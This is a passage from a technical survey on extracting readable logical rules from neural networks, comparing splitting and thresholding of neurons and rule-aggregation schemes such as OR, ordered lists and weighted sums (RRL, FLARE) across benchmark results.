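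The translation is exact for true-or-false inputs. If the neuron is true, its failed conditions have a total weight below the limit, so they all lie inside some maximal set. The rule for that set contains none of them, so the rule is also true. Conversely, if one of the rules is true, only conditions in its maximal set can have failed. Their total weight is below the limit, so the neuron is true.

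An output neuron can also depend on a hidden neuron being false. The procedure then has to list the smallest sets of failed conditions that make the hidden neuron false. The worked example has five such sets, because the neuron is false if $a_1$ is true, if $a_5$ is true, or if any of the three pairs of optional conditions fails.

The tied bias also limits how entangled an AND neuron can be, because it makes the condition with the largest weight necessary for the neuron to fire. An ordinary neuron with a free threshold may have no necessary condition, as in Towell and Shavlik's "at least two of A, C and F".

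Another option is to accept an approximation and measure its error. Leandro does this for neurons with integer weights, which can also be entangled, by giving each candidate formula a similarity score of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the average difference between the outputs of the formula and the neuron over a grid of inputs. For example, "(first or second) and third" scores $e^{-0.125}$, or about 0.88, as a substitute for "at least two of the three", because the two differ on one of the eight true-or-false inputs.

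Integer weights alone seem to give readable neurons very rarely. Most of Leandro's trained networks ended with integer weights, but Leandro reports only one formula that needed no approximation. (That may be too strict, since the three neurons in the published formula for heart disease are also plain conjunctions of their inputs.)

### Results on ten datasets

*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* compares splitting with thresholding on trained neural DNFs. Splitting applies only to the AND neurons. Thresholding still handles the output layer, except in the two multiclass tasks, where the output layer gives probabilities. The table shows how much F1 each method lost in the translation to rules, the number of rules after splitting, and the number of branches in a decision tree trained on the same data.

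| Dataset | Conditions | F1 of soft network | Loss with thresholding | Loss with splitting | Rules | Tree branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK | Given | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 4.0 | 49 |
| Mushroom | Given | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.029 | 3.8 | 18 |
| Car evaluation | Given | 0.963 | 0.122 | 0.027 | 25.7 | 109 |
| Mammalian genes | Given | 1.000 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 21.5 | 424 |
| Fission yeast genes | Given | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.013 | 21.8 | 393 |
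| Budding yeast genes | Given | 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.007 | 48.4 | 1,521 |
| *Arabidopsis* genes | Given | 1.000 | 0.085 | 0.007 | 26.7 | 582 |
| Breast cancer | Learned | 0.718 | 0.050 | 0.003 | 5.0 | 18 |
| Diabetes survey | Learned | 0.882 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 27.6 | 31,394 |
| Covertype (forests) | Learned | 0.859 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 38.9 | 868 |

On the seven datasets with given conditions, splitting removed between 78 and 96 per cent of the loss from thresholding. Much of that loss therefore came from a poor translation of what the AND neurons had learned.

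The results on the three datasets with learned conditions are less convincing. Splitting was slightly worse than thresholding on Covertype, and on all three the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. One reason may be that the proof assumes inputs of exactly −1 or 1, while a learned condition can have any truth degree in between. On Covertype, an ordinary neural network produces the conditions and does not guarantee such inputs. The paper gives this as a possible cause, along with the difficulty of the task.

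(Two of the losses do not match the F1 scores printed elsewhere in the paper. For breast cancer, the rules scored higher than the soft network. For Covertype, they scored 0.823, which corresponds to the loss with thresholding.)

On all four gene networks, the extracted sets are slightly smaller than the true ones, which have between 23 and 54 rules.

The comparison with decision trees is less fair than it looks. On the gene data, the trees have about as many levels as there are genes, which suggests that a single tree had to predict every gene, while the neural DNF has separate rules for each one. A tree also has branches for both answers, whereas the rules for a true-or-false class list only the true cases. For car evaluation and Covertype, the neural DNF's count leaves out the output layer, which a reader needs to get from the conjunctions to a class. The larger trees are sometimes more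 accurate, as on Covertype, where the tree scored 0.914 and the rules 0.823.

Some of the extracted rules would be shorter as counts. In one network for budding yeast, gene 2 switches on if at least two of three conditions hold: gene 1 is on, gene 2 is on, gene 8 is off. The program lists this as three separate rules. The count has a natural meaning, which is that gene 1 promotes gene 2, gene 8 suppresses it, and gene 2 stays as it was if the two cancel out. Gene 7 has five rules of four conditions each, which together mean that at least four of the same five conditions hold.

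### Half-true values in the hidden layer

Splitting does not work as well for the output layer, because its inputs are the outputs of the AND neurons, and these can lie well between −1 and 1. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* illustrates the problem with a small network in which an output neuron has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 on two hidden neurons. As an OR neuron with a tied bias, it has a bias of 1.28. When all five input statements are false, the hidden neurons output −0.523 and 0.537, and the value entering the output neuron's tanh is

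$$3.43 \times (-0.523) + 1.28 \times 0.537 + 1.28 = 0.17,$$

so the output is true. If we round the hidden values to −1 and 1, the value becomes $-3.43 + 1.28 + 1.28 = -0.87$, and the output is false. Neither hidden neuron has changed its true-or-false answer, but the output has.

We would get the wrong rule if we assumed exact inputs and split the output neuron in the same way. An OR neuron with a tied bias ignores a true input whose weight is less than half the largest, unless other inputs are true too. We would therefore delete the second hidden neuron, since it would never matter on exact inputs. But it does matter in the soft network, because the first hidden neuron is only half false.

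Keeping both hidden neurons happens to give the right answer here, because a plain OR of the two is true in the same cases as the soft output: when $a_1$ and $a_5$ are false and either $a_4$ is true or $a_2$ and $a_3$ are both false. This fits the paper's finding that thresholding the output layer worked better than splitting it. But thresholding can also fail. If the smaller output weight were 0.9 instead of 1.28, the output for this input would be false, and keeping both neurons would be wrong.

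The penalty on half-true hidden values reduces this problem but cannot remove it. The penalty on uneven weights also protects less than it seems to, and entangled AND neurons often appear despite it. In the formula that Baugh and colleagues give, this penalty covers only the weights of the output layer. If the later experiments used the same formula, nothing in it directly discouraged uneven weights in the AND neurons.

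### When the exact answer is too long

The time needed to split a neuron grows exponentially with the number of inputs it uses, and the experiments allowed at most 180 seconds. Thresholding is much faster. The paper suggests making the network sparser before splitting it.

A faster algorithm would not help if the exact translation is too long to read. Suppose a neuron has one weight of 6 and twenty weights of 0.5. Up to five of the twenty conditions with smaller weights can fail, since five of those weights add up to 2.5, which is below the limit, and six add up to 3, which is not. There are 15,504 ways to choose five conditions from twenty, so an exact translation has 15,504 rules with 16 conditions each. The same logic can be written in one line as a count, "the first condition and at least 15 of the other 20".

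Towell and Shavlik found that SUBSET's individual rules were often easier to understand than M-of-N rules, although SUBSET produced far too many of them. A doctor can judge a conjunction of three findings by imagining one kind of patient. To judge "at least 15 of these 20 findings", the doctor would have to consider thousands of combinations, some of which may make no medical sense.

### Small gates in a product neuron

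Towell and Shavlik attribute most errors in extracted rules to the combined effect of many weak links that the rules leave out. Product neurons have the same fault, although they have no sum and no bias. In a product AND with true-or-false inputs, each failed condition with gate weight $m$ multiplies the output by $1 - m$. If we count an output above one half as true, the neuron is true when

$$\prod_{\text{failed}} (1 - m_i) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_{\text{failed}} -\ln(1 - m_i) < \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

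This is the same kind of test as in the tied-bias neuron. Each failed condition adds a penalty, and the neuron is true as long as the total penalty stays below a limit. If a condition's gate weight is 0.5 or more, its penalty alone reaches the limit, so the condition is necessary. Any one condition with a smaller gate weight can fail without making the neuron false, but they can't all fail together.

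With signed gate weights of −1, −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −1, a product neuron computes the same function as the example at the start of this section. It outputs 0.7 if one of the three middle conditions fails and 0.49 if two fail. Rounding the gates at 0.5 leaves "not $a_1$ and not $a_5$", which is the rule that is true on twice as many inputs as the neuron is.

The difference between 0.7 and 0.49 is small, so a later layer of the soft network may hardly react when the output crosses one half. Many small gates together can cause a larger error. Suppose three gates are fully open and fifty others have a weight of 0.05. With the first three conditions true, the output is 0.51 if 13 of the other fifty fail and 0.49 if 14 fail. If outputs above one half count as true, the neuron computes "the first three, and at least 37 of the other fifty", while the rounded rule has only the first three conditions.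 Splitting the neuron into conjunctions that match it exactly would produce about 350 billion of them, so the small gates have to close during training, or the user has to accept a rule that ignores them.

A neuron that takes a minimum does not have this fault, but it cannot count how many conditions hold. A DNF network of minimum and maximum neurons therefore needs three AND neurons for the function that one entangled neuron computes.

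## Whether rules should be joined by OR or added up as evidence

A network that computes every rule exactly still has to turn many rules into one answer. There are three common ways to do this:

- In an OR, one true rule is enough for the class, whatever the other rules are. DR-Net and the networks of Perreault and colleagues work this way.
- In an ordered list, the first rule that holds determines the answer. RL-Net and NeuRules learn such lists.
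- In a weighted sum, every rule that holds adds points to the score of each class or subtracts them, and the class with the highest score is the answer. RRL and FLARE work this way.

If $T_r$ is the truth degree of rule $r$, $w_{rc}$ the points it gives to class $c$ and $b_c$ the starting score of that class, the weighted sum is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_r w_{rc}\,T_r.$$

A weighted sum can reproduce both an OR and an ordered list of rules. If a positive score means "yes", a score that starts at −0.5 and gains one point for each rule that applies works as an OR. Weights of 4, −2 and 1 produce an ordered list of three rules, because each rule outweighs all the later ones together. A network with a linear output layer could therefore learn either form, but its training doesn't favour them.

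The three forms differ in how easily a reader can judge a single rule. With an OR, a doctor can justify a diagnosis by pointing to one rule, and deleting a bad rule affects only the patients whom no other rule covers. In an ordered list, the fifth rule applies only if the first four fail, so nobody can judge it alone. In a sum, a rule worth 0.7 points may decide one patient's diagnosis and make no difference to another's, depending on which other rules hold.

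### Eight rules or three hundred

RRL has layers of AND and OR neurons, followed by a linear layer whose weights stay continuous. Perreault and colleagues compared it with their own network, whose output comes from an OR neuron. The table shows averages over five-fold cross-validation.

| Dataset | Network | F1 | Rules | Conditions per rule | True rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | OR | 100 | 8.0 | 3.00 | 100% |
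| Tic-tac-toe | RRL | 100 | 313.6 | 2.02 | 75% |
| MONK-2 | OR | 79.22 | 18.6 | 5.65 | 53% |
| MONK-2 | RRL | 95.26 | 101.0 | 2.07 | 0% |
| Kidney disease | OR | 98.08 | 6.8 | 2.49 | unknown |
| Kidney disease | RRL | 98.91 | 35.0 | 1.05 | unknown |
| Adult (income) | OR | 65.38 | 69.2 | 22.53 | unknown |
| Adult (income) | RRL | 80.31 | 2,855.2 | 4.02 | unknown |

On tic-tac-toe, the OR network found only the eight winning lines, while RRL used hundreds of neurons, most of which had too few inputs to describe a line of three.

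RRL's loss function favors keeping extra rules because they can lower the loss even when the answer is already correct. If the right class leads by 2 points, the cross-entropy loss is 0.127, and another rule that adds 1 point to the lead lowers it to 0.049. In a discrete OR network, one rule that covers a board already makes the output 1, so a second rule for the same board cannot lower the loss, and pruning removes it.

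However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output layer, partly because RRL had 1,024 logical neurons and the OR network had 128. Perreault and colleagues also restart dead rules, round the weights one at a time while checking the loss, and prune the result. They write only that the excess rules "could be a consequence" of the linear layer. Another hint is that MLLP, RRL's all-logical predecessor, also found eight rules of three conditions in Bizzaro and Daniele's tests.

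On MONK-2, a linear layer can use much shorter rules than a DNF formula. The target is that exactly two of six statements are true, which takes 15 long conjunctions in DNF. A weighted sum can instead start at −3.5, add 3 for every true statement, and subtract 2 for every pair of statements that are both true. With two true statements the total is $-3.5 + 6 - 2 = 0.5$. With one or three it is −0.5, and with any other number it is lower still, so the total is positive only when the target holds. The sum uses 21 rules with at most two conditions each, and none of them is a rule of the DNF formula. RRL's high score is therefore compatible with its failure to recover a single true rule.

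RRL's lead on Adult is probably exaggerated. Perreault and colleagues report a score of 70.47 for XGBoost, ten points below RRL, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 80.64 for XGBoost and 80.72 for RRL. RRL's scores may be macro-F1 while the other methods' scores are the F1 of one class, which would also inflate RRL's lead on MONK-2.

On kidney disease, the two designs are about equally accurate but produce different kinds of knowledge. Perreault and colleagues merged the five RRL networks into one with 13 rules, which classifies all 400 patients correctly. Four rules from their own OR network do the same. Most of RRL's rules are single risk factors. For example, abnormal red blood cells add 0.30 points to the score for the disease, and a serum creatinine of at most 1.27 subtracts 1.00. The OR network learns combinations of findings that always occur with the disease. Perreault and colleagues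 think either form could be more useful, depending on the user, but note that applying RRL's rules requires a small calculation for every patient.

A score that adds up rules can be awkward to follow. For example, haemoglobin of at most 13.0 adds 0.22 points, and haemoglobin above 12.5 subtracts 0.23. A patient at 12.8 satisfies both rules, so they nearly cancel out.

### Reading the heaviest rules first

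When there are too many rules, Wang and colleagues recommend starting with those that have the largest weights and working down. They explain that rules with small weights mostly adjust the output slightly, which improves accuracy but makes the network harder to read.

Their example is a network that predicts which bank customers will open a deposit account after a sales call. The most heavily weighted rule requires a balance between −122.5 and 2,606.1, a married customer, fewer than five calls in this campaign, a successful earlier campaign and at least one earlier contact. The last condition is redundant, since an earlier campaign cannot have succeeded without a contact. They conclude from the five most heavily weighted rules that middle-aged married people with a low balance are more likely to open an account.

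The five rules do not fully support the conclusion. Two of them do not include marriage as a condition, and one of the other three requires a balance between about 1,757 and 7,017. Those three rules give points for being married only when the customer also meets several other conditions. Rules with smaller weights may give unmarried customers as many points in total. Small contributions can add up, so reading only the rules with the largest weights is the same mistake as dropping many weak links from a neuron.

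### A classifier made of short rules with points

FLARE, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez published in November 2026, adds up the evidence from its rules and is designed to keep them short. Each standard model has 100 rules with one condition and 20 that can have more. The full version averages eight such models, trained on different splits of the data. Averaging sums gives another sum, so the result is still a single list of rules with points.

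The following calculation comes from a small version of FLARE with 35 rules, trained to predict income from census data. The person is a 27-year-old woman with a master's degree who has never married and works 40 hours a week. A positive total means the model predicts an income of at most $50,000.

| Rule | Points | Truth degree | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | −1.13 |
| Relationship is "not in family" | +1.79 | 1.00 | +1.79 |
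| Age is young | +1.13 | 0.92 | +1.04 |
| Age is young or younger, never married, hours are fairly high or lower | +0.87 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| Education is postgraduate | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Sex is female | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Hours are low or lower | +1.16 | 0.19 | +0.22 |
| Age is young adult | +0.47 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| The other 28 rules together | | at most 0.10 each | about +0.5 |
| Total | | | +2.85 |

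A reader can check each line and see that her degree counted against the prediction but was outweighed. It is harder to find out how the model treats a characteristic in general, such as being a woman, because the reader has to collect every rule that bears on it. Being female adds 0.33 points, another rule adds 2.36 points only for women whose relationship is "unmarried", and the relationship "wife" subtracts 0.64.

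Some rules are hard to explain from the list alone. A "very high" capital gain subtracts 3.94 points, as expected, but a "high" one adds 3.42, which makes a low income more likely. Another rule subtracts 0.72 points for people from Scotland with little education and a fairly high capital gain, a description that can fit very few people.

### FLARE's accuracy

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tuned FLARE and 18 other methods with the same budget on 42 tabular datasets. The table shows macro-F1 for FLARE and the methods most relevant here.

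| Method | How it combines its parts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Sum of trees | 78.78 |
| XGBoost | Sum of trees | 78.67 |
| EBM | Sum over features and pairs of features | 77.86 |
| Random forest | Average of trees | 77.80 |
| FLARE | Sum of rules | 77.67 |
| RuleFit | Sum of rules and measurements | 74.40 |
| Logistic regression | Sum of measurements | 73.72 |
| CART | A single tree | 73.48 |
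| RRL | Sum of rules | 69.99 |
| CLASSY | Ordered list | 68.59 |
| RIPPER | OR | 66.59 |
| DR-Net | OR | 66.08 |
| RL-Net | Ordered list | 65.89 |
| NeuRules | Ordered list | 65.83 |

FLARE scores far higher than the other rule learners and about one point lower than the boosted trees. The gap to the best methods is wider on the 30 two-class tasks of TabArena, where FLARE ranks a positive example above a negative one with probability 0.825, compared with 0.841 to 0.850 for the boosted trees and EBM.

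In 2021, Wang and colleagues ranked RRL level with LightGBM and just behind XGBoost on 13 datasets, but in the new test it was almost nine points behind XGBoost. Part of the difference may come from network size. The new test tried logical layers of up to 256 neurons, whereas *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* used up to four layers of up to 2,048 neurons each.

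Sums are at the top of the table and lists and ORs are at the bottom, but the difference may not come from adding. RRL also adds, and it scores only slightly more than CLASSY and less than logistic regression, which has no rules. The methods also differ in many other ways. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez built FLARE step by step, 100 single-condition rules reached 73.62, about the same as logistic regression. The largest later gain, 2.42 points, came from merging eight models.

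### Better weights for the same rules

A more direct test is to keep a learner's rules and change only how they are combined. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez took the finished rules of four published learners, treated each rule as a true-or-false feature, and fitted new points by logistic regression. They did the same with an equal number of random rules of the same size. The learners ran with their default settings in this test, so RRL starts from 67.00 rather than 69.99.

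| Learner | As published | Own rules, new points | Random rules, new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.00 | 71.34 | 66.26 |
| RL-Net | 63.53 | 66.64 | 52.49 |
| GradTree | 60.76 | 61.51 | 51.82 |
| DR-Net | 57.89 | 59.49 | 51.16 |

New points raised RRL's score by 4.35 points, RL-Net's by 3.11 and GradTree's by 0.76. DR-Net's gain of 1.60 was not significant.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also built 30 random trees of depth five, with up to 960 leaves in total, and fitted points to the leaves without searching for good rules. These trees scored 72.24, more than any of the four learners with old or new points. They conclude that how the rules are weighted is the main factor in performance.

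Their data support a narrower claim about adding. RRL already adds up its rules, so its gain must come from better points rather than from switching to a sum. In GradTree, exactly one leaf applies to each example, so there is nothing to add, and new points can only change the answer at a leaf. DR-Net is the only one of the four that joins its rules by OR, and replacing the OR with a sum brought no significant gain. The new fit also gave all classes equal importance, which macro-F1 rewards, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to how the rules are combined.

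The choice of rules still matters, even though random trees succeed. Their 960 leaves divide the data finely enough that assigning good points to the leaves is sufficient. When the number of rules was the same, learned rules beat random ones by 5.08 to 14.15 points. Searching for good rules matters when there are few of them, as readers prefer.

Two experiments in FLARE test the effect of adding up the rules' contributions. In the first, only the rules with the largest contributions counted towards each decision. With the ten largest, macro-F1 fell by one point on average, by 2.44 points on datasets with several classes and by 0.32 on those with two. With the five largest, it fell by 3.17 points. For a two-class problem, a doctor could read ten contributions per patient and lose little accuracy. Both settings still add up several rules, whereas in a rule list or an OR one rule is enough to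 decide.

In the second experiment, each rule could give points to only one class, as rules in an OR or a list do. The score fell by 5.35 to 27.61 points on three datasets with more than two classes, but rose by only 0.64 on a two-class dataset. This makes sense because a rule can count against one of two classes by supporting the other, but evidence against one of five classes leaves four possible, which a rule that supports only one class cannot represent.

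### A perfect score without the true rules

The most important result in the FLARE study comes from four small artificial tasks. Each has ten true-or-false concepts and five classes, and each class follows from a known conjunction of concepts. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained FLARE on these tasks normally, and also with random conditions so that it learned only the points.

Every version had a perfect macro-F1 of 100, but they differed in the share of true conjunctions that some rule in the model computed exactly. Rule search raised this share from 0.42 to 0.90 with eight merged models, and from 0.08 to 0.46 with a single model.

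A model that adds up rules as evidence can classify perfectly without containing the right rule. For example, if a class requires two concepts, the model can start at −1.5 and add one point for each concept present, so that the score is positive only when both are. Its list then has a separate rule for each concept, but no rule that requires both together.

Even the 0.42 partly reflects the small size of the tasks. Ten concepts allow only 180 conjunctions of two conditions, and the eight models have room for 160 rules of that length, so random rules will often match a true one. The 0.90 is also only the share of the true rules that appear among the listed ones. A model can contain nine tenths of the true conjunctions among hundreds of others, leaving the reader to work out which are true.

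On real data, how much the search helps depends on the number of candidate conditions. When it was possible to list every single-condition rule, doing so scored 0.59 points more than searching for 100 of them. The search made a large difference in finding the topic of a scientific paper from its words and citations. On the Cora dataset, it raised accuracy from 45.0 to 70.6 per cent with one way of describing the neighbouring papers and from 51.7 to 72.6 per cent with another. Random conjunctions of rare words are almost never true, so they aren't useful however many points each is given.

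### Concepts from images

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested FLARE on classifying pictures into 200 bird species using 112 named concepts, 717 kinds of scene using 102 concepts, and five groups of skin diagnoses using 12 concepts. They trained it on either human-labelled concepts or concepts predicted by another network, but always tested it on predicted concepts. The scores are macro-F1.

| Data | Concepts in training | FLARE | Logistic regression | Best other rule learner |
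|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Predicted | 43.93 | 43.58 | 38.50 |
| Birds | Labelled by people | 44.27 | 45.53 | 40.41 |
| Scenes | Predicted | 12.44 | 10.89 | 7.06 |
| Scenes | Labelled by people | 12.73 | 12.69 | 8.35 |
| Skin | Predicted | 45.35 | 36.52 | 31.77 |
| Skin | Labelled by people | 35.06 | 39.53 | 36.65 |

FLARE beats the other rule learners in every row but the last, where RRL is ahead. Its advantage over logistic regression, which gives each concept a weight, is less consistent. The two are close on birds, and each wins once on skin diagnoses.

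The search for rules did not help on the two larger datasets. In a separate comparison, with models trained on the human labels, FLARE scored 39.07 on birds with rule search and 39.46 with random rules. On scenes it scored 10.84 with rule search and 11.92 with random rules. The models had 960 rules for about a hundred concepts, so adjusting the points given to each rule could be enough, whichever rules they had. A rule such as "has a red crown and a short bill" in these models may therefore be there by chance, and its presence is no evidence that the combination matters for identifying the bird.

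### How small a sum can be

The standard eight-model version of FLARE scores 77.24 without tuning, but it keeps 269 different rules on average, which is too many to read in one sitting. The small version that produced the income example has one model and starts with 40 rules. Over the 42 datasets, it keeps 33 rules with 1.4 conditions each and scores 74.00.

This is 3.24 points below the standard version but 4.02 above RRL. RuleFit scores 74.40 with 378 rules, and the difference is not significant. An even smaller FLARE model, with 18 rules, scores 72.04, which is still higher than any other gradient-trained rule learner in the benchmark. Among rule lists short enough to read, FLARE's are clearly the most accurate in these tests. However, with 1.4 conditions per rule, they are closer to a table of risk factors than to the conjunctions that logical neurons are usually meant to learn.

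### Rules that overlap

Deleting a duplicate rule from a discrete OR doesn't change its answers. In a sum, however, two copies worth 0.5 points each add as much as one rule worth 1 point, so deleting a copy changes the score. Readers of a sum therefore have to merge overlapping rules before they can interpret the points.

Exact copies of a rule are easy to merge, but rules that partly overlap are harder. In the income model, an unmarried woman receives 3.18 points in total from three rules: "unmarried", "female" and "unmarried and female". The combined rule's 2.36 points are what remains after subtracting the points from the other two, so the same rule would have a different value if the rules alongside it were different.

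Innerebner and colleagues discourage overlap in their news network, whose neurons are all logical, by adding a training penalty that grows when neurons in the same layer have similar weights. Without the penalty, the formula extracted at a threshold of 0.5 averaged 2,475 logical operators instead of 91, although the network ranked articles almost as well (0.687 against 0.692 with the penalty). The difference in length was not statistically significant with only five runs per setting, but the formulas also became steadily shorter as they strengthened the penalty.

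The penalty does not remove all redundancy. Innerebner and colleagues print six rules from one network, all of which an article must satisfy to count as relevant. Two pairs of rules are identical. Three of the six are always true, because they exclude only articles that are both between 30 minutes and an hour old and more than a day old, which is impossible. Together, the other three require that an article is not between 30 minutes and an hour old, and that it is at most a day old unless it belongs to a particular section of the newspaper.

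A penalty on weights cannot detect this kind of redundancy, because it does not depend on which conditions exclude or imply one another. "The relationship is wife" and "the person is married and female" share no conditions but describe nearly the same people. Removing such repetition requires checking the rules against the data. Perreault and colleagues do this after training, deleting a rule if another covers the same examples.

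Users can shorten RRL's list of rules by using fewer neurons, strengthening the penalty on large weights, or deleting dead and redundant rules after training. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* adds a trainable temperature to the final softmax, which also made the networks smaller. This may work because the temperature can widen the right class's lead all at once, so the network no longer needs extra rules to do it.

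### Rules that change from run to run

Training starts from random weights, so two people with the same data can get different rules. Perreault and colleagues see some value in this because an equivalent set of rules can offer a new insight, as "no O on this diagonal" does in tic-tac-toe. They also warn that users may draw different conclusions from the same data.

Their results suggest that networks learn the most consistent rules when few other rules fit the data. In the main tic-tac-toe test, all five networks found the same eight lines. On MONK-2, the networks found only about half of the true rules. After merging the five kidney networks, the researchers had four sets of four rules that classified every patient correctly. The sets differed only in the measurement thresholds of one rule. A doctor would probably regard them as the same finding, although a word-for-word comparison would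 count them as different.

More often, researchers measure how much the score varies between runs. FLARE's average macro-F1 varied by only 0.11 points over three random seeds. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), which learns rules to predict the next event in a sequence, reports the spread over four seeds. On a dataset of holidays, its test loss was 0.147 with a standard deviation of 0.082 for the rules as first learned, and 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.001 after a symbolic clean-up. Innerebner and colleagues average their scores and formula lengths over five runs. None of these figures measures whether each run learns the same rules, and a steady score doesn't guarantee that it does.

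Training runs can differ more when rules are summed than when they are joined by OR. If two conditions usually occur together, one run can give most of the points to the first and another run to the second, with almost the same predictions. Averaging eight models, as FLARE does, should even out such differences, but it also lengthens the list. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez state that they did not measure how stable the rules are across seeds or how well people understand them.

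Researchers who don't test readers usually count something instead. Perreault and colleagues count rules and conditions, Wang and colleagues count the connections in the network, and Innerebner and colleagues count logical operators. These counts can conflict. On tic-tac-toe, RRL's rules are shorter on average than the true ones, but RRL produces about 39 times as many.
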